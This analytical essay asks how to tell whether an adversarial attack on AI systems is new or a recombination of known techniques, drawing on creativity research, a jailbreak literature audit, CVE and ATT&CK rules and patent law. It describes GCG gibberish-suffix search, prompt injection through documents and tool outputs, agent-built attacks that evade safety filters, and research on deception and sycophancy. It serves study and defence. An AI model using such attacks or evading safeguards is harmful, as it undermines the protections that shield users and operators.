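# How to judge whether an adversarial attack is new or a recombination of known ones

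## What it means to call an attack new

An adversarial attack is an input, or a method of making inputs, that causes an AI system to fail in a way its makers tried to prevent. The best-known early examples involve images. In one, changing the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small for a person to see causes an image classifier that had labeled it correctly to label it a gibbon. Attacks on chatbots use text. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write attack software, includes a harmless example. The chatbot is supposed to obey its user and treat any other text as data, but a short string of characters in that other text makes it ignore the user's request and print the word "Hacked".

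Papers on attacks usually present their attack as new, and critics often reply that it only recombines old tricks. The dispute matters in practice because, if later attacks are mostly mixtures of earlier ones, a defence against the parts might also work against mixtures that nobody has made yet.

An attack instance is one particular input that makes a system fail, such as the altered panda. A technique is a repeatable way of producing instances. If the same search software, run against two chatbots, returns two strings with hardly a character in common, those are two instances of one technique. A primitive is a technique that an analyst chooses to treat as a basic part from which others are built, though another analyst may split it further. Prior art is everything published or otherwise known before a stated date. A recombination is an attack whose parts, and the way of joining them, were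 all in the prior art, even if nobody had tried that particular mixture. If the parts are old but someone had to invent the way of joining them, the attack is not a recombination.

### A relation with four places

The claim "this attack is new" is incomplete on its own, much like "this town is far away", which is neither true nor false until someone adds from where. A complete claim states what is new, compared with which prior art, at which level of description, and for what purpose.

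*Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (Yang and Tuzhilin, 2026) scores the newness of an object *x* against a set *T* of existing objects. The score must be zero if *x* is identical to some member of *T*, and above zero otherwise. The paper leaves the meaning of "identical" to the domain. In art, for example, *The Starry Night* on a T-shirt is still *The Starry Night*. For attacks, whether two count as identical depends on the level at which they are described. Let *L* be a rule that turns an attack into a description, which might be its exact wording, its technique or the weakness it exploits. Then *x* is new relative to *T* at level *L* when no attack *t* in *T* has *L*(*t*) = *L*(*x*).

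Adding works to *T* can remove an attack's newness but never create it. Making *L* coarser has the same effect, because two attacks that match under a detailed description also match under any summary of it. An inventor who wants to call an attack new can therefore choose a short reading list for *T* and a fine-grained description for *L*, and a sceptic can do the reverse, without either of them re-examining the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safety controls, groups instances by the mechanism they use, so two prompts with no words in common can fall into the same category. Researchers disagree about what the categories should be.

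The choice of *T* alone can decide whether an attack counts as new. In *Claudini*, agents added routines to existing attack software to help a search escape dead ends, and the paper classes these as the main source of genuinely new ideas in the experiment. One of them is iterated local search, for which the paper cites a handbook chapter from 2003. The routine may be new to this family of attacks, but it is over twenty years old in optimisation.

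Purpose mostly matters because it shapes the other parts of the judgement, though it is not itself part of the comparison. For example, a bounty programme compares a report with those it has already received, while a historian compares it with all earlier work. Purpose also determines how large a difference must be to matter, and no formula can set that threshold.

### New to its maker, new to the field

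In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". A surprising and valuable idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the child was no less imaginative for that. Every claim that an idea is historically new needs the qualifier "so far as anyone knows", because a later search may find an earlier example.

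*Claudini* describes two agents, one running on Kimi K2.6 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, that independently arrived at the same algorithmic idea. The idea could be psychologically new for both, but at most one of them could have been the first to have it.

The psychological sense of newness is hard to apply when the maker is an AI system. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) applied Boden's distinction to agents that worked on machine-learning competitions. They measured newness to the maker by comparing each attempt with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, and newness to the field by comparing it with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions per competition. The first comparison does not cover the model's training data, which they acknowledge may include the human solutions. An agent could therefore reproduce a published trick and have it count as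 new to the maker, provided it had not already used the trick in that run. The same would be true of an agent that produces attacks, since the attack literature is also public.

### Combination, exploration, transformation

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) also sorts new ideas by how they come about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. In *Claudini*, for example, an agent developing attacks combined a smoothing step from one published search method with a scoring rule from another, then built its later versions on the hybrid.

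Exploratory creativity means finding things nobody had noticed within an established style of thinking, without changing its rules. The routines for escaping dead ends fit this description because they changed how the software searched, but it was still the same kind of search for the same kind of string.

Transformational creativity changes a rule so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden's example is the chemist Kekulé, who made it possible to think of benzene as a ring by dropping the constraint that organic molecules had to be open strings of carbon atoms. For chatbots, a plausible counterpart is prompt injection, the kind of attack in the "Hacked" example. In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types a request that the model ought to refuse. Prompt injection drops the assumption that the attacker talks to the model, because the hostile instruction sits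 in a document or a tool's output that the model reads on someone else's behalf. A security engineer might object that programs have mistaken data for commands for decades, and that this is exploration of a very old space. Boden has no rule for settling the argument. She concedes that any rule change, however trivial, allows previously impossible structures, and that someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

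Bhushan and colleagues turned the three kinds into a ranking, with 0 for routine, 1 for combinational, 2 for exploratory, 3 for a mixture of those two and 4 for transformational. Three annotators who applied the scale to 300 attempts agreed fairly well (0.724 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), so the labels are usable, at least for machine-learning code. But Boden did not propose this order. She defends combination as worthy of respect, citing Shakespeare's images, and considers it the hardest of the three for a computer to do well.

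### Dissimilarity and surprise

People use "novel" both for what is very different from earlier work and for what nobody would have expected, but something can be one without being the other. Yang and Tuzhilin mention a keyboard with its letters in an untried order, which is new but surprises no one because everyone knows that letters can go in any order. Conversely, a small change can be surprising, as when changing one word turns a dull sentence into a joke.

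An attack can be obvious even if nothing like it has been published. The first spoken attack on the first chatbot to accept speech would have had no close published counterpart, but any practitioner would have tried it within the hour. *Claudini* describes the reverse case. An agent running on GPT-5.5 was asked to write better software for forcing a model to print a random string, and within eight attempts it found that the string itself would fit in the input. This is a small change to the starting point of a known method, yet the paper calls it the most surprising behaviour in the study. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, the variant did worse than older methods after tuning.

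Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured the dissimilarity and surprise of research ideas separately. Their AI agents proposed training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and human researchers submitted 30 ideas for comparison. AI judges with web search scored each idea from 1 to 100 on both measures. Dissimilarity is how much what the idea does differs from anything in the literature. Surprise is how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would have been to come up with it. The judges scored each measure independently and considered only the core mechanism, ignoring how complex the method was and whether it worked. Three models judged every idea twice, and Chen and colleagues averaged the six results.

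The two scales treat combinations differently. A substantive combination that no single earlier method contains belongs at 41 to 60 for dissimilarity, since it is still recognisably related to known techniques. The same combination can reach 61 to 80 for surprise if most researchers would not have thought to try it. (Patent law keeps a similar pair of questions apart.)

Neither score measures worth. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that a judge had rated above 60 for surprise. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, which is close to what the filter guarantees. Separate behavioural audits were more informative, and in these the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A check by Bhushan and colleagues suggests that relying on distance alone is risky.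 They scored working solutions to one competition as if they were entries in another. These answers to the wrong problem averaged 2.39 out of 4 for historical novelty, against 1.42 for the most novel agent on its real task and 0.74 for human gold medallists.

### How a combination can be a discovery

*Claudini* is good evidence that an attack shouldn't be dismissed just because it recombines known parts. Its agents started from a library of 33 published attack methods and made most of their progress by merging components and tuning settings. The paper reports no fundamental algorithmic novelty. Yet the best result got past a safety filter on 80% of harmful test requests that the agents had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Against the model trained to resist injection, the best agent-written methods succeeded every time, while the best older method, after tuning,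 succeeded 82% of the time.

Knowing the existing methods doesn't tell you which combinations will work. Thirty-three methods allow 528 pairs and 5,456 triples, even before counting the different ways to join them. In one run, the agents added the same borrowed trick to two different base methods. The error fell to 0.54 with one and was 8.66 with the other, but they tuned only the first, so the gap overstates its advantage. The agents learned which base the trick suited, which was information the library didn't contain.

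Boden argues that pairing two ideas, which a computer can do forever, has value only if there is some intelligible link between them. For an attack, the link would be an explanation of why one part helps the other. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi, 2019) modelled tens of millions of papers and patents and could predict most of the next year's new combinations of content. The improbability of a combination accounted for up to half of the likelihood that it would win outsized citations and major awards. Citations reflect attention as much as merit, and attacks on AI systems may not follow the same pattern as science at large. Still, the result suggests considering how improbable a combination was before dismissing it.

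### Who needs the verdict, and what mistakes cost

A defender has the most to lose from misjudging whether an attack is new. Suppose a company trains its chatbot against every known primitive and claims that this covers future attacks because they will be mixtures of those primitives. If it mistakes a new attack for a recombination, it leaves open a hole that it believes is closed. The opposite mistake wastes engineers' time on variants that existing defences already stop. Even a correct verdict of "recombination" provides less safety than it seems to. The *Claudini* attacks that never failed against the hardened model were made mostly of published parts. Chen and colleagues had agents train a small model to resist prompt injection, as measured by one benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection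 benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting attacks and need to reject duplicates, but they differ in what they reward. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for generative AI, offers $500 to $15,000 depending on impact, the quality of the report and when it arrives, and says rewards follow potential harm, "not technical novelty". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets answers to all five of its forbidden biology questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and raised the reward to $50,000. An earlier programme at Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for attacks that were both universal and "novel". Paying twice for one flaw costs a programme some money, but wrongly rejecting a report as a duplicate can leave the flaw unfixed and discourage the researcher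 from reporting again. The researcher can hardly contest the decision if confidentiality terms like OpenAI's keep earlier submissions secret.

Reviewers who accept claims of novelty too easily fill the literature with old techniques under new names. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of published attacks on language models, found one attack under 29 different names. But if reviewers are too strict, they keep out combinations that defenders needed to know about. *Claudini* also warns that comparing a new method with older attacks at their default settings can overstate its novelty. Careful tuning alone improves many older attacks substantially, so the new method's lead may come from tuning.

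People who assess research by AI systems use the verdict on novelty as evidence of what those systems can do next. Crediting a system with invention when it only retrieved known methods makes it look more capable than it is. In *Claudini*, the best agent's error was 0.12 when it started with the full library of earlier methods and 2.12 when it started with just one of them, which means that much of its strength came from human work. But an assessor who concludes only that there was "no fundamental novelty" will underrate a system that outperformed every published method it started from.

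The order of work follows from the four places. The assessor first decides what to compare and at what level of detail, then searches the prior art and compares the attack with it claim by claim. Similarity scores between texts can help with the search, once the assessor knows what they measure. The assessor then tries to rebuild the attack from known parts. A successful rebuild is weak evidence of recombination if the same parts could rebuild any attack, so the assessor needs controls to show that the attempt could have failed. Finally, the assessor runs experiments on the attack itself to find out what it does to a model and by what mechanism.

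## Choosing what is compared, and at what level of detail

In a paper, "a new attack" may mean a new input, a new technique for making inputs, a new search method for finding them, a new target, or a new kind of access for the attacker. Each claim needs different evidence, so the assessor has to identify which one the paper makes before reading any earlier papers.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), attack software from 2023, shows how easily people confuse attack instances, techniques and search methods. It adds a string of gibberish to a request that a chatbot ought to refuse, then uses calculations from inside the model to improve the string step by step. The finished string is an attack instance, adding gibberish to a request is a technique, and the procedure for improving the string is a search method. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, the audit of published attacks on language models, lists GCG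 and the strings it produces as separate attacks. A faster program that produces the same kind of string would be new as a search method, but a defender who already filters out gibberish may not need to change anything.

The target is what the attacker wants. The auditors distinguish four: forbidden output, forbidden actions, private information, and disruption of the service. If a model writes malicious code, the attacker has obtained forbidden output, and if it also runs the code, a forbidden action. One attack they cite made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as much reasoning text while still answering correctly, which costs the operator money. Exhausting a service is an unusual target in the jailbreak literature but an old one in network security.

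Access is what the attacker can read or influence. Some attackers can read a model's internal weights, some can only type prompts, and some can only plant text where the model will read it. A prompt injection may reuse a persuasive message from ordinary jailbreaks and differ only in access. If a paper's main advance is that its attack no longer needs the weights, the paper should state this, because comparing techniques alone would not reveal it.

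### One attack at four levels

Suppose someone publishes the first version of GCG that changes several positions in the string at each step. Whether it counts as new depends on how much of that description the assessor uses when comparing it with earlier attacks.

| Level of description | The attack at this level | Does an earlier attack match? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The string it found for one request | No |
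| Search procedure | Improves gibberish by changing several positions per step | No |
| Audit category | GCG | Yes |
| Cell in the audit's coarse grid | Gets forbidden output by disguising text | Yes, including ciphers and misspellings |

The audit's GCG category holds 67 attacks, 27 of which their papers presented as new. Those papers and the auditors can both be right. The auditors recommend splitting the category, with multi-position search as one of the parts. That split would change the first multi-position search attack from old to new at the category level, even though nobody had learned anything more about it.

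*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well commercial models resist jailbreaks, defines three levels: primitives, composites and variants. A composite specifies which primitives an attack contains and how they are arranged. A variant is a composite with every detail filled in, down to the file format of a fake document. The test uses 67 primitives, 21 of which are optional extras such as a made-up persona. Including or omitting each optional primitive allows about two million combinations, and the total number of valid variants exceeds 100 million.

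Nearly all of those variants are new as variants, because nobody has run them, but none contains a new primitive. Most real disagreements will be about composites, since an arrangement of known parts may or may not itself be known. Timm and colleagues also adapted most primitives instead of copying them, reasoning that companies patch prompts once they circulate widely. They therefore treat two prompts as the same primitive when they share a mechanism, even if the wording differs. Their list leaves out search methods that adapt to a model's responses, so GCG does not fit at any of the three levels.

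Coarse categories differ in their boundaries as well as their size. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families and matches them to earlier schemes. Three of those schemes put getting a model to play a character under different headings: "cognitive hacking", "pretending" and "virtualization". An earlier study of persuasion had listed forty techniques under thirteen strategies, which Giarrusso and colleagues condensed to six groups. They put role play and persuasion in different families, whereas the audit puts both in one branch, for deception and psychological manipulation. A prompt that combines a role with an emotional appeal therefore mixes two families in their scheme but fits within a single branch of the audit's.

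### What the audit counted

Four researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published *Talk is (Not) Cheap* in May 2026. They took 932 papers from a public database and had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract every named attack on models in use, leaving out attacks on training. For each attack, the model recorded whether the paper presented it as its own or credited earlier work. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers.

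The team then merged spellings, aliases and duplicates, partly by hand, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another search method, under 11 names in 259. The team needed explicit rules to avoid merging too much, such as folding GCG into a general label like "gradient-based". They then sorted the attacks into 507 categories, with the language model making 95.2% of the assignments. Of the categories, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers wrote the other 106 as placeholders for attacks they knew of from elsewhere or thought possible.

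| Period | Papers mentioning attacks | Mentions | Presented as new | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% |
| Early 2026 (to 10 April) | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% |

The percentages in this table are shares of mentions, so the high figure in 2023, the fall and the recovery don't necessarily reflect changes in inventiveness. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with nine older ones scores 10%, however original the new attack is. The 2023 figure is also based on only three papers. About half of the rise from 14.7% in late 2024 to 20.4% in early 2026 comes from papers mentioning fewer attacks, 6.8 on average instead of 8.1. The other half comes from papers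 presenting slightly more attacks as their own, 1.38 each instead of 1.18.

The share of attacks presented as new differs considerably depending on whether we count mentions or distinct attacks. Over the whole period, 18.4% of mentions were of attacks that the paper presented as new. Of the 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 (45%) kept that status after checking.

The auditors checked claims of novelty only lightly. Cross-references flagged 76 suspicious entries, such as two papers claiming the same attack, and after reading them the auditors withdrew 33 claims. Fifteen of the 33 were generic labels, and only five were rediscoveries that failed to credit the original. These checks miss an old technique under a new name if no other paper contradicts the claim, so the auditors call the 1,133 an upper bound. The extraction also introduced an error in the other direction by missing about a tenth of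 the attacks in a sample of 13 papers, all of them lesser-known.

### How far the sorters agreed

Two experts independently classified 115 of the attacks and chose the same one of the 507 categories for 70.4% of them. The auditors also have a coarser grid of 24 cells, made by crossing the four targets with six kinds of defence an attack might get past. On that grid the experts agreed 86.1% of the time. Using the coarser grid could not have lowered agreement, because every category belongs to exactly one cell. For 18 of the 34 attacks the experts had categorised differently, both categories were in the same cell.

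In 29 of the 34 cases, one expert accepted the category the language model suggested and the other wanted a more specific one from the same branch. They mostly agreed on what the attack was but differed over how specifically to describe it. One expert judged the model's choices correct 92% of the time and the other 72%, a large gap for two specialists using the same codebook. The instruction to "use the closest category" is therefore probably not precise enough.

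Two models agreed less often. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks that Gemini had sorted, using the same instructions, it chose the same category for 63.0%, the same cell for 80.5%, and the same target for 94.5%. The samples differ, so the gap between models and experts may not mean much. But a judgment that two attacks are the same is fragile if it rests on one model putting them in the same fine-grained category, since the second model chose a different category for more than a third of the attacks.

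The coarse grid is more dependable but much less informative. Its largest cell contains 125 categories, so a defender learns very little from knowing that a new attack belongs there.

### What could have failed to fit

Of the 2,521 attacks, 161 matched no category. The papers had presented 41 of these as new, so any new type of attack should have been among them. The auditors checked those 41 by hand and found none that needed a new category. About fifteen were umbrella terms such as "semantic manipulation". Others were attacks on the training process, attacks on systems that are not language models, or tests wrongly extracted as attacks. Roughly eight were borderline. Several of those matched existing categories under another name, and others had unusual targets, such as language models that forecast time series.

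Taken alone, this result suggests that the literature has stopped producing new types. It is weaker than that, because it's hard to say what an attack would have had to look like to be left over. The model that did the sorting was allowed to answer that no category fitted, so failure was possible in principle. But its instructions also asked for the "closest" category, and 60 categories turned out to be catch-alls that each absorbed ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, took in 126. The team had also developed its main categories from the attacks in the literature, adjusting the boundaries until nothing naturally belonged in two places. A scheme fitted to a collection in this way will naturally cover that collection. (The general problem of claims that no evidence could contradict goes well beyond taxonomies.)

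The grid's five empty cells are more informative. One is for attacks that disrupt a service using images, audio or video. The auditors explain that the papers do contain such attacks, including altered video that makes a model produce more than 200 times its usual output, but that the sorting put them in neighbouring cells. The sorting therefore hid an attack that should have opened a new cell even at the coarse level.

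One check used papers from outside the collection. An independent survey cited 26 attack papers within the audit's scope, and 18 of them were missing from the 932. The taxonomy still covered the techniques in all 18, because other papers in the collection cited them. The check therefore shows that the collection is fairly complete, but not that the categories can accommodate an attack nobody has seen. The researchers added two categories after the sorting was over, so the list was at least open to additions.

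This is hard to reconcile with another statement in the audit, that about one-fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy". That figure is the share of mentions in the table above, which records papers' claims about themselves. An attack extends a taxonomy only if it needs a new category. Only 401 categories contain any attacks, so at most 401 attacks can have been the first in their category. Even if all of those were among the 1,133 with novel status, and all 41 unmatched claims were too, about 690 attacks with that status would still have joined a category that already contained an attack.

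The two findings are compatible if they concern different levels of detail. Many attacks may be new as search methods or as detailed techniques while hardly any need a new category. The auditors did not try to rebuild any of the attacks, so neither finding measures how many are recombinations.

### Rules from software security

People who catalogue ordinary software flaws have had to decide for more than twenty years when two reports describe the same thing. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a shared identifier. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), a draft guide from the nonprofit that helps run the list, gives the example of a program with five flaws of two types, spread across two versions and three input fields. An analyst could reasonably issue one identifier if all five flaws arrive in one report, two by splitting on type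 or on version, three by splitting on input field, or five by counting each flaw. Under the rule at the time, the analyst would split on both type and version and issue four.

That rule depended on people agreeing about types, but they disagreed. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a proposal written for the US Department of Homeland Security, pointed out that a type could refer to a flaw's cause, its impact or the way an attacker exploits it. It recommended asking whether developers could fix each flaw independently. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), use this test. Flaws that can be fixed independently should get separate identifiers, but if an analyst is unsure whether they can be, the flaws should share one. If one error occurs only when another does, the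 two count as a single flaw.

This test is attractive for attacks on AI because it compares them by what fixes them and ignores their wording. Two jailbreaks would count as one if any fix for the first also stopped the second, which researchers can check by experimenting with defences. But it is hard to decide what counts as a fix. If a filter for one exact phrase counts, every paraphrase would be a separate attack, whereas retraining the whole model might stop hundreds of unrelated attacks and so make them count as one. The CVE Program leaves the interpretation of "independently fixable" to judgement even for ordinary software, where a fix is usually a specific change to the code. Its rules also say that getting around an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability, which could exclude a great many jailbreaks.

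A CVE identifier is not evidence of a new technique. MITRE mentions that the same kind of overflow in the username field had affected more than twenty file-transfer servers. Servers that share no code get separate identifiers for it, although the attacker does much the same thing to each new target.

For techniques, the closer model is ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do when they attack a computer network. MITRE's 2020 design paper describes four levels. A tactic is the intruder's goal, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way to reach it, such as copying stored credentials out of the operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific way, such as taking them from one file, and a procedure is exactly how a known group did it. MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020 because some entries had become very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour. This meant that a count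 of techniques told readers little, and the audit's catch-all categories have the same fault.

When a new behaviour turns up, the editors decide whether to create a technique, add a sub-technique, or widen an existing entry, a process MITRE describes as "as much of an art as it is a science". They ask whether the behaviour is a specific way of doing something already listed, whether defenders need different data to detect it or different measures to stop it, and whether practitioners would think of it as a separate thing. It should usually go into an existing entry if the way it works and the defence against it are both conceptually the same as those already listed. If a behaviour has several steps and some are already in the catalogue, the editors look for the feature that distinguishes it.

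ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also has tactics and techniques, and the same questions apply to it reasonably well. Hiding instructions in a document would be a separate technique from typing them into a chat, because the defender has to watch a different source of text and can respond by limiting what the model may do with it. A new character for the model to play would be at most a new procedure. The multi-position version of GCG is probably a sub-technique, or a procedure if the same defences stop it. Absence from such a catalogue doesn't prove that an attack is new. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK draws mainly on public reports of real incidents, so a technique that researchers have known for years may be missing because nobody has reported an intruder using it.

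### A form for stating the unit

The assessor can put these choices on one page before reading any prior art. The example is the imagined multi-position version of GCG.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What is supposed to be new | The search method |
| Description | Improves a gibberish string by changing several positions per step |
| Target and access | Forbidden output; the attacker can read the model's weights |
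| Prior art and cut-off date | Papers and public code on attacks on language models, up to the day before publication |
| Differences to ignore | Name, wording of the string, model attacked, settings |
| What would count as a match | Any earlier attack that changes several positions per step, under any name |
| What would not count as a match | An earlier attack that changes one position per step |
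| Verdict one level up | Old: it is a form of GCG |
| Purpose | Deciding whether a paper may call its method new |

Most disputes will be about which differences to ignore, so that entry deserves the most care. The entry for what would not count as a match guards against the audit's problem with catch-alls. If the assessor cannot think of a plausible earlier attack to list there, the description is too broad to support a verdict of "old".

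Reading the prior art sometimes shows that the form was badly designed. The assessor can then revise it, but should keep the first version and give the verdict under both. It also helps to have two people independently fill in the form for a dozen known attacks. If they agree only one level up, the assessor should give the verdict at that level.

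## Searching prior art and comparing claim by claim

After deciding what would count as a match, the assessor needs a cut-off date for the search, because nothing published later can show that the attack was already known. Patent examiners also need a cut-off date. In the United States they used to compare an invention with what existed when the inventor made it. For newer applications they use the filing date, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024). A filing date is much easier to prove. For attacks, the nearest equivalent is the day the paper, code or blog post first became public. If the inventor reported the attack privately to a company before then, the assessor should note that date too, because somebody else may have published the idea in between.

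Judging an attack made by an AI system requires a second date, the end of the model's training data. If a matching source is older than that, the model may have copied it. If the source appeared between the two dates, the model probably didn't copy it (unless it could search the web), but the source still came first.

Searching for an attack by the name its inventors chose will mostly turn up their own paper. A better search starts by describing the attack without their coined terms, then listing what other people might call each part. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe an AI-written research proposal built around a "resonance graph", which had appeared in an earlier paper as a "weighted adjacency matrix". Software can miss such matches too. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, tested an automatic novelty scorer on a proposal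 for "probabilistic opinion pooling". The scorer failed to find the classical work on "linear opinion pooling" and gave the idea 9.79 out of 10, whereas experts gave it 5.67.

The search should also cover older fields, such as optimisation for search methods, network security for attacks that exhaust a service, spam filtering for disguised text, and social psychology for persuasion.

Searching for each part of the attack separately helps. Liu and colleagues built one search tool for a paper's problem, one for its method and one for its findings, then merged the results. The top 90 results contained 48.3% of the relevant earlier papers, compared with 44.4% for a single tool trained on all three and 41.2% for a standard keyword search. Because even the best search missed more than half of the relevant papers, the assessor should also follow citations in both directions, and should record the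 queries and databases used so that readers know what "no match found" covers.

### Finding a source and recognising it

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research documents written by AI. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of these as new proposals, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were showcase examples that two earlier teams had published from their own systems. The experts were told to assume plagiarism and search for the original among papers available by April 2024, when Claude's training data ended.

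They scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers piece by piece. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed sources about every document that scored 4 or 5. These researchers confirmed the overlap in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), seven with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4. Adding the cases in which the researchers could not be reached brings the total to 18 (36%).

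The instruction to be suspicious made a difference. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the "resonance graph" proposal for novelty without looking for copying, and had missed its source. But suspicion can also lead experts to overstate the overlap. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts what they expected to find, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. Their study included no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether 24% is unusually high.

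To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They ran two language models on all 480 and two other tools on 36 of them.

| Detector | Given the source | Searching a paper database | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | – | 0% | – |
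| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | – | 0% | – |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they had the original beside it. Their results were much worse when they had to find the original first, so the search was the bottleneck. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The test also contained nothing but copies, which means that a detector that answered "copied" every time would have scored 100%. (Automatic novelty checks need controls for exactly this reason.)

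### The claim chart and the single source

After gathering the sources, the assessor splits the attack into four claims: its goal (the target on the form), the access it needs, its method, and its effect when the inventors tried it. Each claim gets a row in a table, next to the closest passage from an earlier source. Patent lawyers call this a claim chart. A critic who feels that an attack is "basically GCG" then has to point to the sentence that proves it.

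Patent law has two tests for such a chart. The first is anticipation, the American term for when a single earlier source contains the whole claim. The USPTO's *35 U.S.C. 102 & 103 Workshop* (2018), a training course for examiners, requires that source to contain every element, arranged as in the claim. In Europe, examiners may not combine even two separate examples from one document unless the document suggests doing so, according to *State of the art under Art. 54(2)* in the European Patent Office's guidelines. By that standard, a survey of fifty jailbreaks doesn't anticipate a combination of two of them.

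The USPTO course works through a made-up patent claim for a skin treatment that combines the drug indomethacin with "Compound A", which carries the drug through the skin. Three of the made-up sources in this example have close counterparts in the literature on adversarial attacks.

An earlier document that describes the whole of a claimed drug treatment anticipates the patent claim even if it doesn't mention the chemical process by which the drug works, because the drug worked that way whether or not anyone wrote it down. The examiner may use a second document to prove this, even one that appeared after the cut-off date. Similarly, an old attack can match a new one if both exploit the same weakness, even if the explanation in the old paper was wrong and only a later experiment found the real cause.

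Another source tested a different carrier and remarked that it might be "worthwhile to consider" Compound A. This remark is too vague to anticipate the claim, though it could support an argument that the treatment was obvious. Papers on attacks contain many such remarks, usually under "future work".

In the last source, patients' skin got redder when they were given the drug with Compound A. This failure doesn't anticipate a successful treatment, and it counts against calling the treatment obvious. A failed attack should be treated the same way when judging a later one that works. But if the attack failed on a 2023 chatbot and works on a later one, the chatbot may be the only thing that has changed.

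### Would a skilled person have combined them?

Most disputed attacks pass the first test, since no single paper contains all of their parts. The second test is whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field who knew the earlier sources. The leading American case on obviousness is KSR v. Teleflex, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2007.

In this case, Teleflex held the rights to a patent on an accelerator pedal that drivers could slide forwards or backwards, with an electronic sensor on a pivot that stayed still. Asano's earlier patent already described a sliding pedal with a fixed pivot. Chevrolet had sold trucks with sensors attached to the pedal assembly, and an inventor named Smith had advised mounting the sensor on a part that did not move, so that its wires would not wear out. The patent office had rejected a broader version of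 the claim as an obvious combination, then allowed the narrower one because of the fixed pivot. It did so partly because the search was incomplete. The applicant hadn't listed Asano's pedal, and the examiner never considered it.

A trial judge ruled the claim obvious, but an appeals court reversed the ruling and held that the case needed a full trial. It reasoned that Asano had designed his pedal to solve a different problem, so a designer who wanted to add a sensor would have had no particular reason to start from it. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that the skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". Carmakers were moving to computer-controlled engines, which need electronic pedals, and any competent designer would have seen the benefit of upgrading an existing one.

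Under the judgment, combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious if it produces only predictable results. But showing that every element was already known isn't enough to prove obviousness, because nearly all inventions are built from known things. There should usually also be a reason why a skilled person would have combined the elements in this way.

The Court also accepted that a combination can be obvious because it was obvious to try, if there was a known problem and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. The *Claudini* agents had a finite number of known methods to combine, but the results of combining them were much less predictable.

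Earlier sources can also discourage a combination. The Court cited a case about a battery whose inventor, Adams, used types of electrodes that the literature had warned against. The parts were known, but they worked together unexpectedly well, and the battery was not obvious. Under the definition used here for attacks, it might still be a recombination if the way of joining the parts was also known. The assessor should therefore report separately whether an attack is a recombination and whether it was obvious.

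### Combinations and aggregations

European examiners also check whether the features of an invention interact. According to the EPO's *Combination vs. juxtaposition or aggregation*, features form a true combination only if their interaction produces a technical effect different from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a single transistor is just a switch, but transistors connected as a microprocessor can process data. Without such an interaction, the invention is an aggregation, and the examiner can reject it by showing that each feature was obvious on its own.

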